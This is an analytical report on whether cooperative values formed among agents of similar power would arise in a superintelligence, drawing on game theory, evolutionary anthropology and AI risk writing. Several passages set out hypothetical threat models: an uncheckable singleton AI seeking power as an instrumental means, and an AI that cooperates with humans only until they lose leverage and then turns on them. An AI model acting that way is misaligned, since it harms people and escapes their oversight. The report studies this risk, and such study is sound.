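# How competition among agents of similar power shapes values, and whether this holds for a superintelligence

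## The argument and the terms it uses

Evolutionary accounts of morality trace fairness, loyalty and kindness to early human life, when people lived in small groups and needed one another, and nobody was strong enough to ignore everyone else for long. These accounts interest writers on artificial intelligence (AI) because an advanced AI might develop under very different conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call friendship "a distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting". An AI that never needed allies might not come to value friendship.

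Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rivalry among people of comparable power formed human values.
2. The cooperative part of those values (fairness, loyalty, kindness) depends on that condition.
3. A superintelligence that nobody can constrain would not meet the condition.
4. So it would not come to hold cooperative values by that route.

Step 4 rules out only one route to cooperative values. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists two other ways in which an AI could acquire human morality. It could absorb the moral regularities in the data that people produce, or its developers could instil them on purpose, by writing principles for it or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a faithful digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the original, although the copying or later enhancement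 could corrupt them.

The word "depends" in step 2 is ambiguous. Cooperative values might need comparable power only to arise, so that a villager who became an emperor would keep a villager's conscience, or they might also need it to last, so that he would lose it. The same ambiguity affects step 3, because an AI could grow up among equals and outgrow them, or develop alone and meet rivals later. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, worry about the AI that develops alone. They criticize research that treats the world as a fixed, external source of feedback. Deploying an AI changes how the people and systems around it behave, so what it learned from past data no longer fits the world it acts in. This argument comes close to step 4 but needs no premise about power, because the problem is that such an AI hasn't had practice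 with others who adapt to it.

### Values and power

An intrinsic value is something an agent wants for its own sake and would still want if it stopped being useful. Many authors write "final" or "terminal" where this report writes "intrinsic". An instrumental value is something an agent wants only because it helps the agent get something else. Suppose two grandsons visit their grandmother every Sunday, one because he loves her and the other because he hopes to inherit her house. An observer couldn't tell which was which until she gave the house to someone else and the second grandson lost his reason to visit. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that yields more digits, and would turn on them once destroying them yielded more.

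Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the distinction into a formula:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × progress towards its own goal + α × human payoff

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the AI cares about people. At α = 0, it gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. At any higher value, it also has a reason to give when it gets nothing in return.

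Agents have comparable power when none of them can defeat or do without all the others together, even if some are stronger than others. For example, one of four flatmates might earn the most and win every argument with any single one of the rest, but still be unable to pay the whole rent or outvote the other three. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the same distinction in a December 2025 keynote, describing a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody".

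"Defeat" and "do without" are separate matters, and an agent may become able to do one before the other. Mohseni's model keeps them apart as two kinds of leverage that humans might have over an AI: the AI may need what they supply, or they may be able to make conflict costly for it. Take need first, and an AI with α = 0. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps if humans contribute nothing. Let *h* be the share of all resources that must go to humans, either to leave them as well off as before AI or to keep their labour and institutions running, whichever share is larger. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

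θ < 1 − *h*

If humans need 30 per cent, the AI keeps 70 per cent and uses it at full productivity. This is better than working alone for an AI that would manage only half its full output without humans, but worse for one that would manage 80 per cent. The condition does not include the AI's capability, so a brilliant machine could still have to deal fairly with the people who run its power stations. Capability does matter to the other kind of leverage, because any fixed loss that humans can impose is smaller relative to what a more capable AI can produce. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that AIs will need people less as they become more capable. The assumption is plausible, but much of step 3 depends on it.

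### Superintelligence, singletons and the two theses about goals

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or all humans together, at nearly every task that matters, including engineering, strategy and persuasion. It could still have rivals, because two superintelligences could hold each other in check.

A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level that no other agent or coalition can check. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, it must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A singleton can therefore contain many people who still bargain with one another, and Bostrom thinks it could be good, bad or neutral. Step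 3 concerns only a superintelligence that is itself the singleton.

The alternative is a many-AI world, a future in which many advanced AIs coexist and none can overrule all the rest. It is like a street of competing shops where no shop can set prices for the whole street.

Two further claims come up throughout the debate, and Bostrom's 2012 paper is the usual reference for both. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A chemist can work on medicines or on poisons, and getting better at chemistry does not determine which. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis is less surprising than it sounds, and he claims only that such combinations are possible in principle.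 The thesis matters here because it counters a quick reply to step 4, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would simply see that it ought to be kind. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the thesis fits language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn human values and human knowledge together from the same text. His objection concerns how one kind of AI gets its goals, so it does little to weaken Bostrom's claim about what is possible.

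Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. For example, someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world will both save money. Bostrom's list of such means includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving technology and gaining resources. He warns that the pattern may differ for agents that compete with others of similar power, since their rivals may already hold the available resources.

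### What "competition" covers

The rivalry that forms values in step 1 could be at least three processes. In genetic selection, genes become common because the people who carried them left more surviving descendants. In cultural selection, customs and ideas spread because people teach them, copy them or force them on others. In individual learning, a person tries things and keeps doing what works.

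Genetic selection, cultural selection and learning within one life can produce quite different results. Genetic selection can build in a want that an animal acts on without needing the reason behind it. In Heylighen's example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad. The taste stops the animal from eating the berry before poisoning can kill it, and the animal doesn't need to know anything about poison. Cultural selection can favour ideas that leave their holders with fewer descendants, as the long history of celibate priesthoods suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares think cultural selection played a large part in widening human sympathy. They link the end of most slavery to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, and they suggest that this belief spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries. Habits that a person picks up within one life tend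 to be the easiest to drop. One commenter on Millidge's talk remembered learning as a child to ask their parents for lifts, and dropping the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. The commenter argued that caring about a friend is different and much more robust because it is a product of evolution.

An AI need not go through the same mixture. A language model has no ancestors who had to survive among rivals, but it learns from writing shaped by centuries of cultural selection. Training by reward looks more like learning within one life. If developers and customers keep some AI systems and retire others, that is a kind of selection among variants, which Mohseni also models. The origin of human kindness therefore has some practical importance, because human text may carry a large part of that kindness if it came mostly through culture. But if kindness rests mainly on inherited feeling,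 a machine could learn everything people have written about it and still not want to be kind.

### Three conclusions from one premise

People who accept something like step 1 have drawn three different conclusions about advanced AI.

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that a superintelligence would lack kindness, because minds could serve the purpose kindness served for our ancestors without being kind. Step 4 leaves open whether a superintelligence could become kind by some route other than competition among agents of similar power. Ruling that out requires showing that human data and deliberate training would fail too, and Heylighen and *Against Coercion* disagree with Soares on this point. His view does not depend on step 3. He expects an AI to turn out unkind even if it trained among other agents and had to get along with them, because its mind would work differently from a human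 one. Showing that a superintelligence will have rivals would therefore not refute him.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that a superintelligence would lack the urge to dominate, because AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Heylighen says much the same of language models. This argument applies the reasoning of steps 1 and 4 to dominance instead of kindness, and it has the same gap. An AI with no intrinsic wish for power might still seek it as a means to other goals, as instrumental convergence predicts.

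These two conclusions are compatible, since an AI could lack both kindness and the urge for power. But lacking the urge would not make up for lacking kindness. The AI may still find power useful for almost any goal, and it would have only instrumental reasons to treat people well. On Mohseni's account, those reasons disappear once people have no leverage left.

The last conclusion, which Millidge explores, is that many competing AIs would develop values like ours. This is consistent with the first two steps but conflicts with step 3, since every AI would have rivals. It also requires comparable power to be sufficient for cooperative values, at least when combined with other conditions such as repeated dealings and a memory for who cheated, whereas step 2 only makes it necessary. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues instead that competition could leave the most influential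 AIs with selfish tendencies. Even if the AIs did come to treat one another fairly, their power would be comparable to each other's but perhaps not to ours. Whether they would also treat people fairly depends on step 2 and on whether values that arise among equals extend to those outside the group.

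## Why cooperation pays among agents of similar power

A clear account of why equal power favours cooperation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two farmers can each help with the other's harvest or stay at home. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains 0 and the other gains 5, because he gets help without doing any work in return.

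Each farmer does better by staying at home whatever the other does. He gains 5 instead of 3 if his neighbour helps, and 1 instead of 0 if his neighbour doesn't. Two farmers who meet only once and care only about their own harvests will therefore both stay at home and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had helped.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Harvests come round every year, and this gives each farmer a way to punish the other. Suppose each helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Whether it keeps both farmers honest depends on four numbers:

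- T, the gain from cheating (here 5)
- R, the reward for cooperating (here 3)
- *d*, the fallback payoff, which is what an agent gets in each round once cooperation has broken down (here 1)
- δ, the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one, from 0 up to but not including 1

Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end. A farmer who thinks his neighbour has a one in ten chance of moving away before next year can't have a δ above 0.9.

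A farmer who cooperates for ever gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). If he cheats now, he gets T once and the fallback payoff ever after, which adds up to T + δ*d* / (1 − δ). Cooperation is stable when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − *d*)

With the farmers' numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If one of them buys a machine that brings in most of his harvest without help, and his fallback payoff rises to 2.5, his threshold becomes 2/2.5, or 0.8. He then has to care much more about future years to keep cooperating. At a fallback of 3 the threshold reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough, because he gains as much alone as he does from cooperating and so loses nothing when his neighbour retaliates.

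In this model, growing power raises *d*. The machine raises it by making the farmer need his neighbour less, and a band of armed men who could seize the neighbour's crop would raise it too. In either case, the neighbour can no longer punish cheating enough to deter it, even though the farmer is no greedier or less patient than before. The condition has to hold for each farmer separately, so one machine is enough to break the arrangement, however patient the other farmer is.

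The two farmers might still agree on new terms. The machine owner, whose fallback is 3, won't help in return for 3, but he might for 4. If his neighbour accepts 2, which is still better than his fallback of 1, and cheating still yields 5, then the machine owner's threshold for δ is 0.5 and his neighbour's is 0.75, so the arrangement is stable again if both have a δ of at least 0.75. As one farmer grows more powerful, cooperation first becomes less equal, then ends when no division of the joint gain of 6 leaves both better off than their fallbacks. In this example, that happens once the stronger farmer can get 5 alone. Mohseni's condition for a deal between humans and an AI has the same structure.

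These thresholds are minimums. Oliver Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, proved for a broad class of games that if Grim cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can. But Grim copes badly with mistakes. If one farmer falls ill on harvest day and his neighbour takes it for cheating, neither ever helps again. A more forgiving strategy, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round and otherwise withholds, so a single mistake costs one bad round. Because the punishment is milder, the threshold is higher:

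δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − *d*)

With the farmers' original numbers, this threshold is 1, so the strategy would not work for them. With a fallback of 0, the threshold is about 0.67, compared with 0.4 for Grim. Agents who sometimes make mistakes therefore need to depend on one another more than the simple formula suggests.

### Coalitions

In a group, an agent's fallback payoff depends on how many others respond when it cheats. Suppose strengths add, and one agent of strength 3 lives among ten agents of strength 1. If it robs a neighbour and only the neighbour fights back, it keeps what it took, but if four of them fight back, it loses. The strongest member of the group therefore still has reason not to cheat, as long as the others act together.

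This stays true as the agent grows, although it takes more of the others to stop it. At strength 9 it would take all ten. Above 10 the agent beats all of them combined, and they can no longer lower its fallback payoff. Growing from 9 to 11 therefore changes its position more than growing from 3 to 9, because only then does it become stronger than everyone else together. Human groups have joined forces against would-be rulers in the same way, a practice called reverse dominance.

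Strengths rarely add up so simply. If the ten quarrel or can't communicate, and each brings only half of its strength to the joint effort, it takes seven of them to beat an agent of strength 3, and an agent of strength 6 beats them all. Each of the ten would also prefer the others to take the risks of fighting, so forming the coalition is itself a cooperation problem. The agent of strength 3 can also recruit. With four allies, it has a combined strength of 7 against the remaining 6. But it has to offer those four something worth having, and keep offering it for as long as they could change sides. An agent that rules through allies still depends on others, though it may depend on only some of them.

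### Dividing the gains

Power also affects who gets what when cooperation continues. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties would divide a joint gain if either could walk away. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the division that maximizes the product of what each gains over its fallback payoff. For a pie of 10, where one side gets *x* and the fallbacks are *a* and *b*, they maximize

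(*x* − *a*) × (10 − *x* − *b*)

Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units, and each gets its fallback (what it would have without a deal) plus half of whatever is left over. When the fallbacks are equal, the split is 5–5, whether both are 0 or both are 4. If one side has a fallback of 6 and the other has 0, only 4 units are left over, so each side gets 2 of them and the split is 8–2. If the stronger side's fallback rises to 9, the split is 9.5–0.5, and if it rises to 10, there is nothing left to bargain over.

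The solution assumes that both sides bargain equally well and value each extra unit of what they are dividing as much as the last. It gives a reason to expect equally powerful sides to split equally even if neither cares about fairness. It also gives a reason to expect the split to shift gradually as their relative power shifts, with no sudden change until the stronger side no longer needs the weaker one.

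People often don't think that greater power makes a larger share fair. If a strong man has a fallback of 6 because he can beat up his partner, few people would call an 8–2 split fair. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, treat this insensitivity to power as a hallmark of human fairness and ask how it could have evolved.

### Choosing partners

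Their answer relies on partner choice, the ability to leave a bad partner for a better one. The farmers had only each other, so all they could do about a cheat was punish him, which biologists call partner control. In a larger group, a person who gets a bad offer can look for another partner.

If a strong person offers a weak one 2 from the pie of 10, she has no reason to accept when she can quickly find someone of her own strength who will split it 5–5. The strong person needs a partner too, and the other people he might ask can also refuse anything below 5, so his strength no longer improves what he gets if she refuses. In a model by Debove and colleagues, people of different strengths divided a benefit, and the population evolved until the strong shared equally with the weak. This held across different population sizes and proportions of weak individuals.

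This reasoning holds only if the weak are free to leave and the strong need a partner. If a strong person could force others to stay, or could make the whole pie alone, he would again have a high fallback, and the reasoning would no longer support an equal split. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015) studied the role of fallbacks with a behavioural experiment, computer simulations and a mathematical model. In earlier experiments, people who competed to be chosen as partners had become either more generous or more selfish than an equal split requires. From all three methods, the paper concluded that partner choice leads to fairness only when people have equal outside options (fallback payoffs).

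An equal split is not always fair, because one partner may do more of the work. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) simulated a population of 500 individuals who met in pairs to produce something and divide it, partly to test whether evolution would arrive at a proportional split by itself. High-productivity individuals produced 2 units and low-productivity individuals produced 1. Each individual inherited rules for how much to offer each type of partner and the least to accept from them. The first individuals offered nothing and accepted anything. Those who gathered more over their lives left more offspring.

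When new partners were easy to find, offers rose until they matched contributions. When a high-productivity individual worked with a low-productivity one, the first got two-thirds of what they produced and the second got one-third. Two individuals of the same type split evenly. When finding a new partner took a long time, offers stayed very low and whoever controlled the division kept most of what the pair produced. The proportional pattern also appeared when the inherited rules were replaced with small neural networks that had to work for any productivity between 1 and 2.

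Proportional division protects a weak partner from a strong one but does little for a partner who contributes almost nothing. If one side supplied 99 units and the other 1, it would give the weaker side 1 per cent. This example goes well beyond the twofold differences in the simulation, but it follows from the model's logic, since a productive agent can always look for a partner with more to offer.

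*Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment with 336 people, placed in groups of eight whose members differed in how much they owned and how productive they were. Those who were better off could team up with each other and leave out the rest, including people who wanted to cooperate but lacked the means to be attractive partners. Partner choice could then widen the gap in resources.

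People also look for fairness in a partner. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared. When both partners were equally fair, people usually preferred the richer one. When one was rich but stingy and the other poor but fair, they tended to choose the fair one, especially if wealth was likely to change. A reputation for fairness can therefore make up for some lack of power, at least when the difference is modest and might not last.

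### When the players are unequal

Equality of power can mean equal resources, equal skill or equal need of one another, and these don't always favour cooperation in the same way. Hauser and colleagues separated resources from skill in a public goods game. Each player receives an endowment in every round and decides how much of it to put in a common pot. The organizer multiplies each contribution by a number that represents the player's productivity, then shares the pot equally among all players. Each contribution increases the group's total earnings, but the contributor would earn more by keeping the money.

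The condition for full cooperation is the same formula as for the farmers. T is what a player gets by keeping everything while the others contribute, R is what she gets if everyone contributes everything, and *d* is what she gets if nobody contributes, which is her endowment. Full cooperation is provably impossible if one player holds too much of the total endowment. The others then have too little to withhold, so the rich player can ignore their retaliation.

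They tested the theory with 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. From the 20th round on, each round had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, so nobody knew which would be the last. They analysed the 203 pairs who finished. In the table below, "patience needed" is the lowest δ at which Grim keeps the more tempted player contributing, calculated from the formula. "Contributed" is the share of the pair's combined endowment that went into the pot, and "surplus" is how far the pair's total earnings exceeded that endowment.

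| Treatment | Endowments | Multipliers | Patience needed | Contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none suffices | 45.5% | 23.1% |

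Among equally productive players, unequal endowments reduced contributions by about a third. But when the more productive player had the larger endowment, contributions were as high as under full equality, and the surplus was larger than in any other condition. Giving the larger endowment to the less productive player had the opposite effect.

In all three treatments with unequal endowments, the richer player keeps 75 tokens if neither player contributes. Full cooperation gives that player 80 tokens when both are equally productive, 87.5 when the inequalities are aligned and 72.5 when they are misaligned. In the misaligned treatment the richer player does better by keeping the 75, so no threat from the partner can secure a full contribution. Many rich players in that treatment only matched the poorer player's contribution token for token. In 12.4 per cent of rounds both gave 25 tokens, which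 was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. Both players gain from this arrangement, though its terms favour the richer one, who ends the round with 90 tokens while the poorer player ends with 40.

Some inequality can even be necessary for cooperation. In one of the paper's three-player examples, the multipliers are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and δ is 0.3. Full cooperation is impossible with equal endowments because the two less productive players gain too much by withholding. It becomes possible if the most productive player gets four-fifths of the total, the next gets one-fifth and the last gets nothing. The last player still receives a third of the pot, which is more than they would have if endowments were equal and nobody contributed.

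These findings show that agents with quite unequal resources can cooperate, but only if each would lose more from the others' withdrawal than it would gain by cheating. When two players are equally productive, cooperation fails at any δ once one of them holds 80 per cent of the total. With multipliers of 1.9 and 1.3, the more productive player can hold up to about 93 per cent. In simulations where players tried out new strategies and tended to keep those with higher payoffs, cooperation also did not evolve when one player held almost everything.

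The experiment tested nothing this extreme. Its most unequal pairs had a ratio of three to one, and the stakes were small, with an average bonus of $1.70. Players also could not take each other's tokens by force, so the study addresses whether a strong agent can do without others, but not whether it can defeat them.

### Other conditions

Comparable power is not enough by itself. Millidge lists it alongside several other conditions, and the models show how each of them works.

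Cooperation must produce enough that R is higher than *d* for everyone involved. Otherwise, punishing cheating won't help. Two equally strong agents who want the same indivisible thing have nothing to trade, and being equally strong may only make their fight longer.

The agents must also expect to meet again, without knowing which meeting will be the last. If both farmers know that the tenth harvest is the final one, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Helping in the ninth then won't secure help in the tenth, so they have no reason to help in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest. An agent that expects to become stronger than everyone else by a certain date is in a similar position, because nobody will be able to punish it after that. Others who foresee this have reason to stop cooperating early, or to hold the agent back while they can. Hauser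 and colleagues note, however, that cooperation in experiments rarely collapses completely, even when people know the number of rounds.

Cooperation also depends on partners noticing when someone cheats. The farmers can see whether a neighbour turned up, but many kinds of cheating are easier to hide. The farmers' threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 if a cheat's partner notices only half the time, and to about 0.91 if the partner notices one time in ten. Better detection and greater patience can substitute for each other, so a group that watches its members closely can keep even fairly impatient ones honest.

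Memory and reputation extend the incentive to cooperate beyond a single pair. A traveller who never meets the same innkeeper twice has little reason to pay the bill unless innkeepers talk to each other. If they do, no innkeeper will give him a bed after he cheats one of them. The partner-choice models depend heavily on reputation. In the 2017 simulation, Debove and colleagues assumed that each individual knew what a potential partner would offer, and they did not model how that reputation forms. If partners could lie about their offers, fair individuals would have a smaller advantage.

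### Behaviour without values

All of these models explain how agents behave, but not yet what they value. Like the two grandsons, a farmer who helps out of fondness and one who helps for his own benefit behave the same way until helping no longer benefits them.

The models also differ in what happens once equality ends. The simulated players in *Social dilemmas among unequals* keep comparing what they earn with what another strategy would earn. If one of them became rich enough to ignore the others, it would probably soon stop contributing. In the partner-choice simulation, each individual inherits a rule such as "give half to a partner like yourself" and follows it for life. If one of them suddenly gained access to unlimited partners, it would still give half, though its descendants might evolve to give less. Equality can produce fair behaviour in both models, but only the inherited rule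 would persist for a while after equality ended. Following such a rule does not amount to having an intrinsic value, since an individual can follow a rule without wanting anything for its own sake.

Human judgements of fairness fit the calculating version poorly. Baumard, André and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber used bargaining with outside options to explain why people have a sense of fairness. Peter DeScioli (2013) objected that their theory makes fairness depend on supply and demand, whereas people often find competitive market prices unfair. When a shop doubles the price of snow shovels after a blizzard, the new price reflects its customers' worse fallback payoffs, but many of them are still angry. Their sense of fairness may be a rule that evolved when fallbacks were more equal and has persisted, or it may come from something other than bargaining.

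## How rivalry among equals shaped human moral feelings

People resent cheats, feel guilty when they cheat and enjoy seeing a bully brought down, though a rule such as "share equally with a partner like yourself" can spread through a population without anyone having feelings about it. Several evolutionary accounts trace these feelings to life among people of comparable power. The accounts differ on whether the selection came from exchange partners who stopped helping, whole groups that punished, or men who conspired to kill a tyrant.

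### Favours and the emotions that police them

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers published a theory of reciprocal altruism, in which individuals who need not be relatives help each other over time at some risk or loss to themselves. In his example, a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer who jumps in has a one in twenty chance of dying. If the two later swap places and the rescued man jumps in, each replaces a one in two chance of death with about one in ten, because each runs the smaller risk twice, once as rescuer and once while being rescued.

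A man who accepts rescue and never returns the favor does even better than one who returns it. Trivers argued that natural selection shaped human emotions to deal with such cheats. In his account, sympathy and friendship lead people to help each other, and gratitude leads them to return the help. Anger drives people to punish a cheat even when they lose something by doing so, and guilt pushes the cheat to make amends before his partners give up on him. Since people can also benefit from convincingly faking guilt or friendship, Trivers used the theory to explain some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy too.

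In this account, partners do the selecting by withdrawing their help, so they must have something to withhold. Trivers noted that a strong dominance hierarchy works against reciprocal altruism, because a dominant animal can often take what a weaker one might have offered.

Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which pairs of flycatchers, small birds that attack owls together, could help either neighbours who had helped them before or neighbours who hadn't. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the helpful neighbours, two stayed at their own nest and none went to the unhelpful ones. The birds were well suited to reciprocity, since one pair can help about as much as another. But the experiment shows only that they kept track of favours, and they may have done so without anything like gratitude.

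Human foragers fit the theory less neatly. According to *The moral consequences of social selection*, nomadic foragers who help a band member in dire need expect later help from others in the band, not necessarily from the person they helped, so help doesn't balance out between pairs of people. The paper argues that disapproval or punishment by the whole group harmed people who behaved badly, and that this selected for genes for altruism.

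### Keeping the strong in check

Chimpanzees and gorillas have dominant males, and most farming societies have had chiefs or kings. Nomadic foragers usually have neither. *Boehm*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, describes this as a U-shaped history in which hierarchy declined from apes to foragers and rose again with settled life.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explained the dip by reverse dominance, in which followers deliberately control their leaders, guided by a shared disapproval of bossiness. His *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) drew on a cross-cultural survey and found egalitarian behaviour in a wide variety of social and ecological settings. He concluded that no particular environment produces it. Followers begin with criticism and ridicule, and if these fail they may ignore the leader, desert him or, in extreme cases,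 kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a mild version among the !Kung of the Kalahari. When a hunter kills a large animal, his companions complain about how thin it is, and good manners require him to agree.

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argues that people maintain this equality against a human tendency to dominate. According to the Edwardsville page, people want to dominate if they can, but above all to avoid being dominated. Under such conditions, selection would favour people who could control their ambition and sense when the group was turning against them, though it would not necessarily remove the ambition.

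Boehm's evidence comes from societies that anthropologists could observe, including some that did not live by foraging, as he explains in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*. This is good evidence that people in many places hold down would-be rulers. But the claim that our ancestors did so for long enough to change human nature is an inference from recent societies to much older ones.

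Weapons may explain how the weak could restrain the strong. The economist Herbert Gintis, who developed the idea with Boehm and the primatologist Carel van Schaik, summarizes it in a comment published with *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). A chimpanzee rules partly by physical strength, but once humans had lethal hunting weapons, any man could kill any other man who was asleep. Leaders then had to persuade people, and Gintis thinks this rewarded skill with language and politics.

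Gintis also draws on the biologist Paul Bingham, who argued in 1999 that weapons made it much less dangerous for a group to punish an offender. Suppose five people attack one man who fights as well as each of them. If they can reach him only one at a time, he does as much damage in total as he would in a duel, and each attacker suffers on average a fifth of it. If all five can throw spears at once, he lasts only a fifth as long and does a fifth of the damage, so each attacker suffers on average a twenty-fifth of what he would inflict in a duel. The lower risk makes it much easier to recruit people for a coalition against a bully.

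This change is hard to date because wooden weapons rarely survive in the ground. Weapons equalize power only while most people can get them. Armour, warhorses and forts were expensive and helped small groups rule large ones.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives killing a larger role. He distinguishes reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which people plan. In his account, men in early *Homo sapiens* groups repeatedly conspired to kill the most violent among them. Hot-tempered men left fewer descendants, and over perhaps 300,000 years the species became tamer, a process Wrangham calls self-domestication.

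He points out that *Homo sapiens* has a smaller face and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans, and that similar changes often separate domestic animals from their wild relatives. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, breeders selected foxes only for tameness, and some of the descendants developed floppy ears and patchy coats. Critics reply that the founding foxes came from fur farms and may already have carried such traits. Human faces could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as a softer diet.

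Wrangham also co-authored *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), which used ethnographic records from 131 largely non-industrial societies. It records whether people punished adultery, religious offences, offences over food, rape and cowardice in war, and whether the penalties included execution or harm to the offender's reputation, body or property. The study doesn't cover bullying, so it bears on Wrangham's theory only indirectly. It also cannot show whether executions were common enough to affect human evolution.

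Even if Wrangham is right, he describes something closer to docility than to kindness. The killers had to plan, so selection against hot tempers left their capacity for planned violence intact. A group of men who could kill a tyrant could also kill a harmless person who broke their rules, so everyone had reason to fear offending them.

### Needing one another

The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on need than on fear. He argues that early humans came to depend on foraging together because they could no longer get enough food alone. Each person then had an interest in keeping good partners alive and had to be someone others would choose, as in the models of partner choice. Two hunters might have to swap the jobs of driving an animal and spearing it, and whoever did a job had to do it properly. In Tomasello's view, this taught people to see their partners as equals who deserved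 an equal share. Later, as groups grew and competed, people came to treat their group's customs as binding on all its members.

Tomasello and his colleagues tested part of this idea in an experiment published in 2011. Pairs of three-year-olds ended up with unequal numbers of rewards. The child with the larger share was more likely to even out the split if the two had pulled the rewards in together than if the rewards had been lying there. Chimpanzees were no more likely to share after working together. This fits the theory well, although parents start teaching children to share before the age of three, so evolution may not be the only cause.

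Tomasello's account depends on equal need more than equal strength, so it gives a powerful hunter no reason to share once he can feed himself.

### Which moral feelings could survive selection?

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) asked which possible moral principles could survive natural selection. They used a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

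In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects. A table gives each player's fitness, or reproductive success, for every combination of choices. But the players don't simply maximize fitness. They maximize

fitness + moral reward

The moral reward depends on the player's principle:

- Care rewards the choice that leaves the other player best off.
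- Fairness rewards the choice that makes the outcome most equal.
- Authority rewards the choice that puts the player furthest ahead of the other.
- Loyalty rewards helping a player who cooperates and harming one who doesn't.
- Sanctity rewards cooperating whatever the other player does.

Natural selection favors traits only for their effect on fitness. A principle is stable if the people who hold it are at least as fit as any small group of newcomers with different preferences.

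For the two farmers, helping a neighbour who also helps yields 3, and staying at home while he helps yields 5. Suppose a farmer also feels that an equal exchange of help is worth an extra 2. He then gains nothing by cheating a neighbour who is certain to help, but he will stay at home if there is any doubt. Two farmers like this can help each other and get 3 each. If they can recognize a selfish newcomer, they stay at home when they meet him, and he gets only 1.

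A stronger sense of fairness would make them easier to exploit. If the extra value were 3, they would help a newcomer who helped only two times in three. He would average about 3.67, which is more than they get from each other. A farmer who cared enough about his neighbour to always help would do even worse, because a completely selfish newcomer would get 5 from him every time.

Avataneo and colleagues found that each of the five principles is stable in at least some games. Fairness is stable in every type of game, but care is not. Every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different moral outlooks can coexist. A principle can sometimes survive even when it completely overrides fitness, but the population is then never better off than it would be under ordinary self-interested play.

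Some of the definitions are debatable. For example, authority normally involves deference to superiors, which the researchers acknowledge their version leaves out. Players in the basic model can see each other's preferences, although the researchers extend the results to cases where they see them imperfectly. More importantly for the argument about power, both players always face the same choices and payoffs. The model therefore shows that several moral feelings can survive among equals, but it doesn't test whether they would survive if the players were unequal.

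### Envy, revenge and hostility to outsiders

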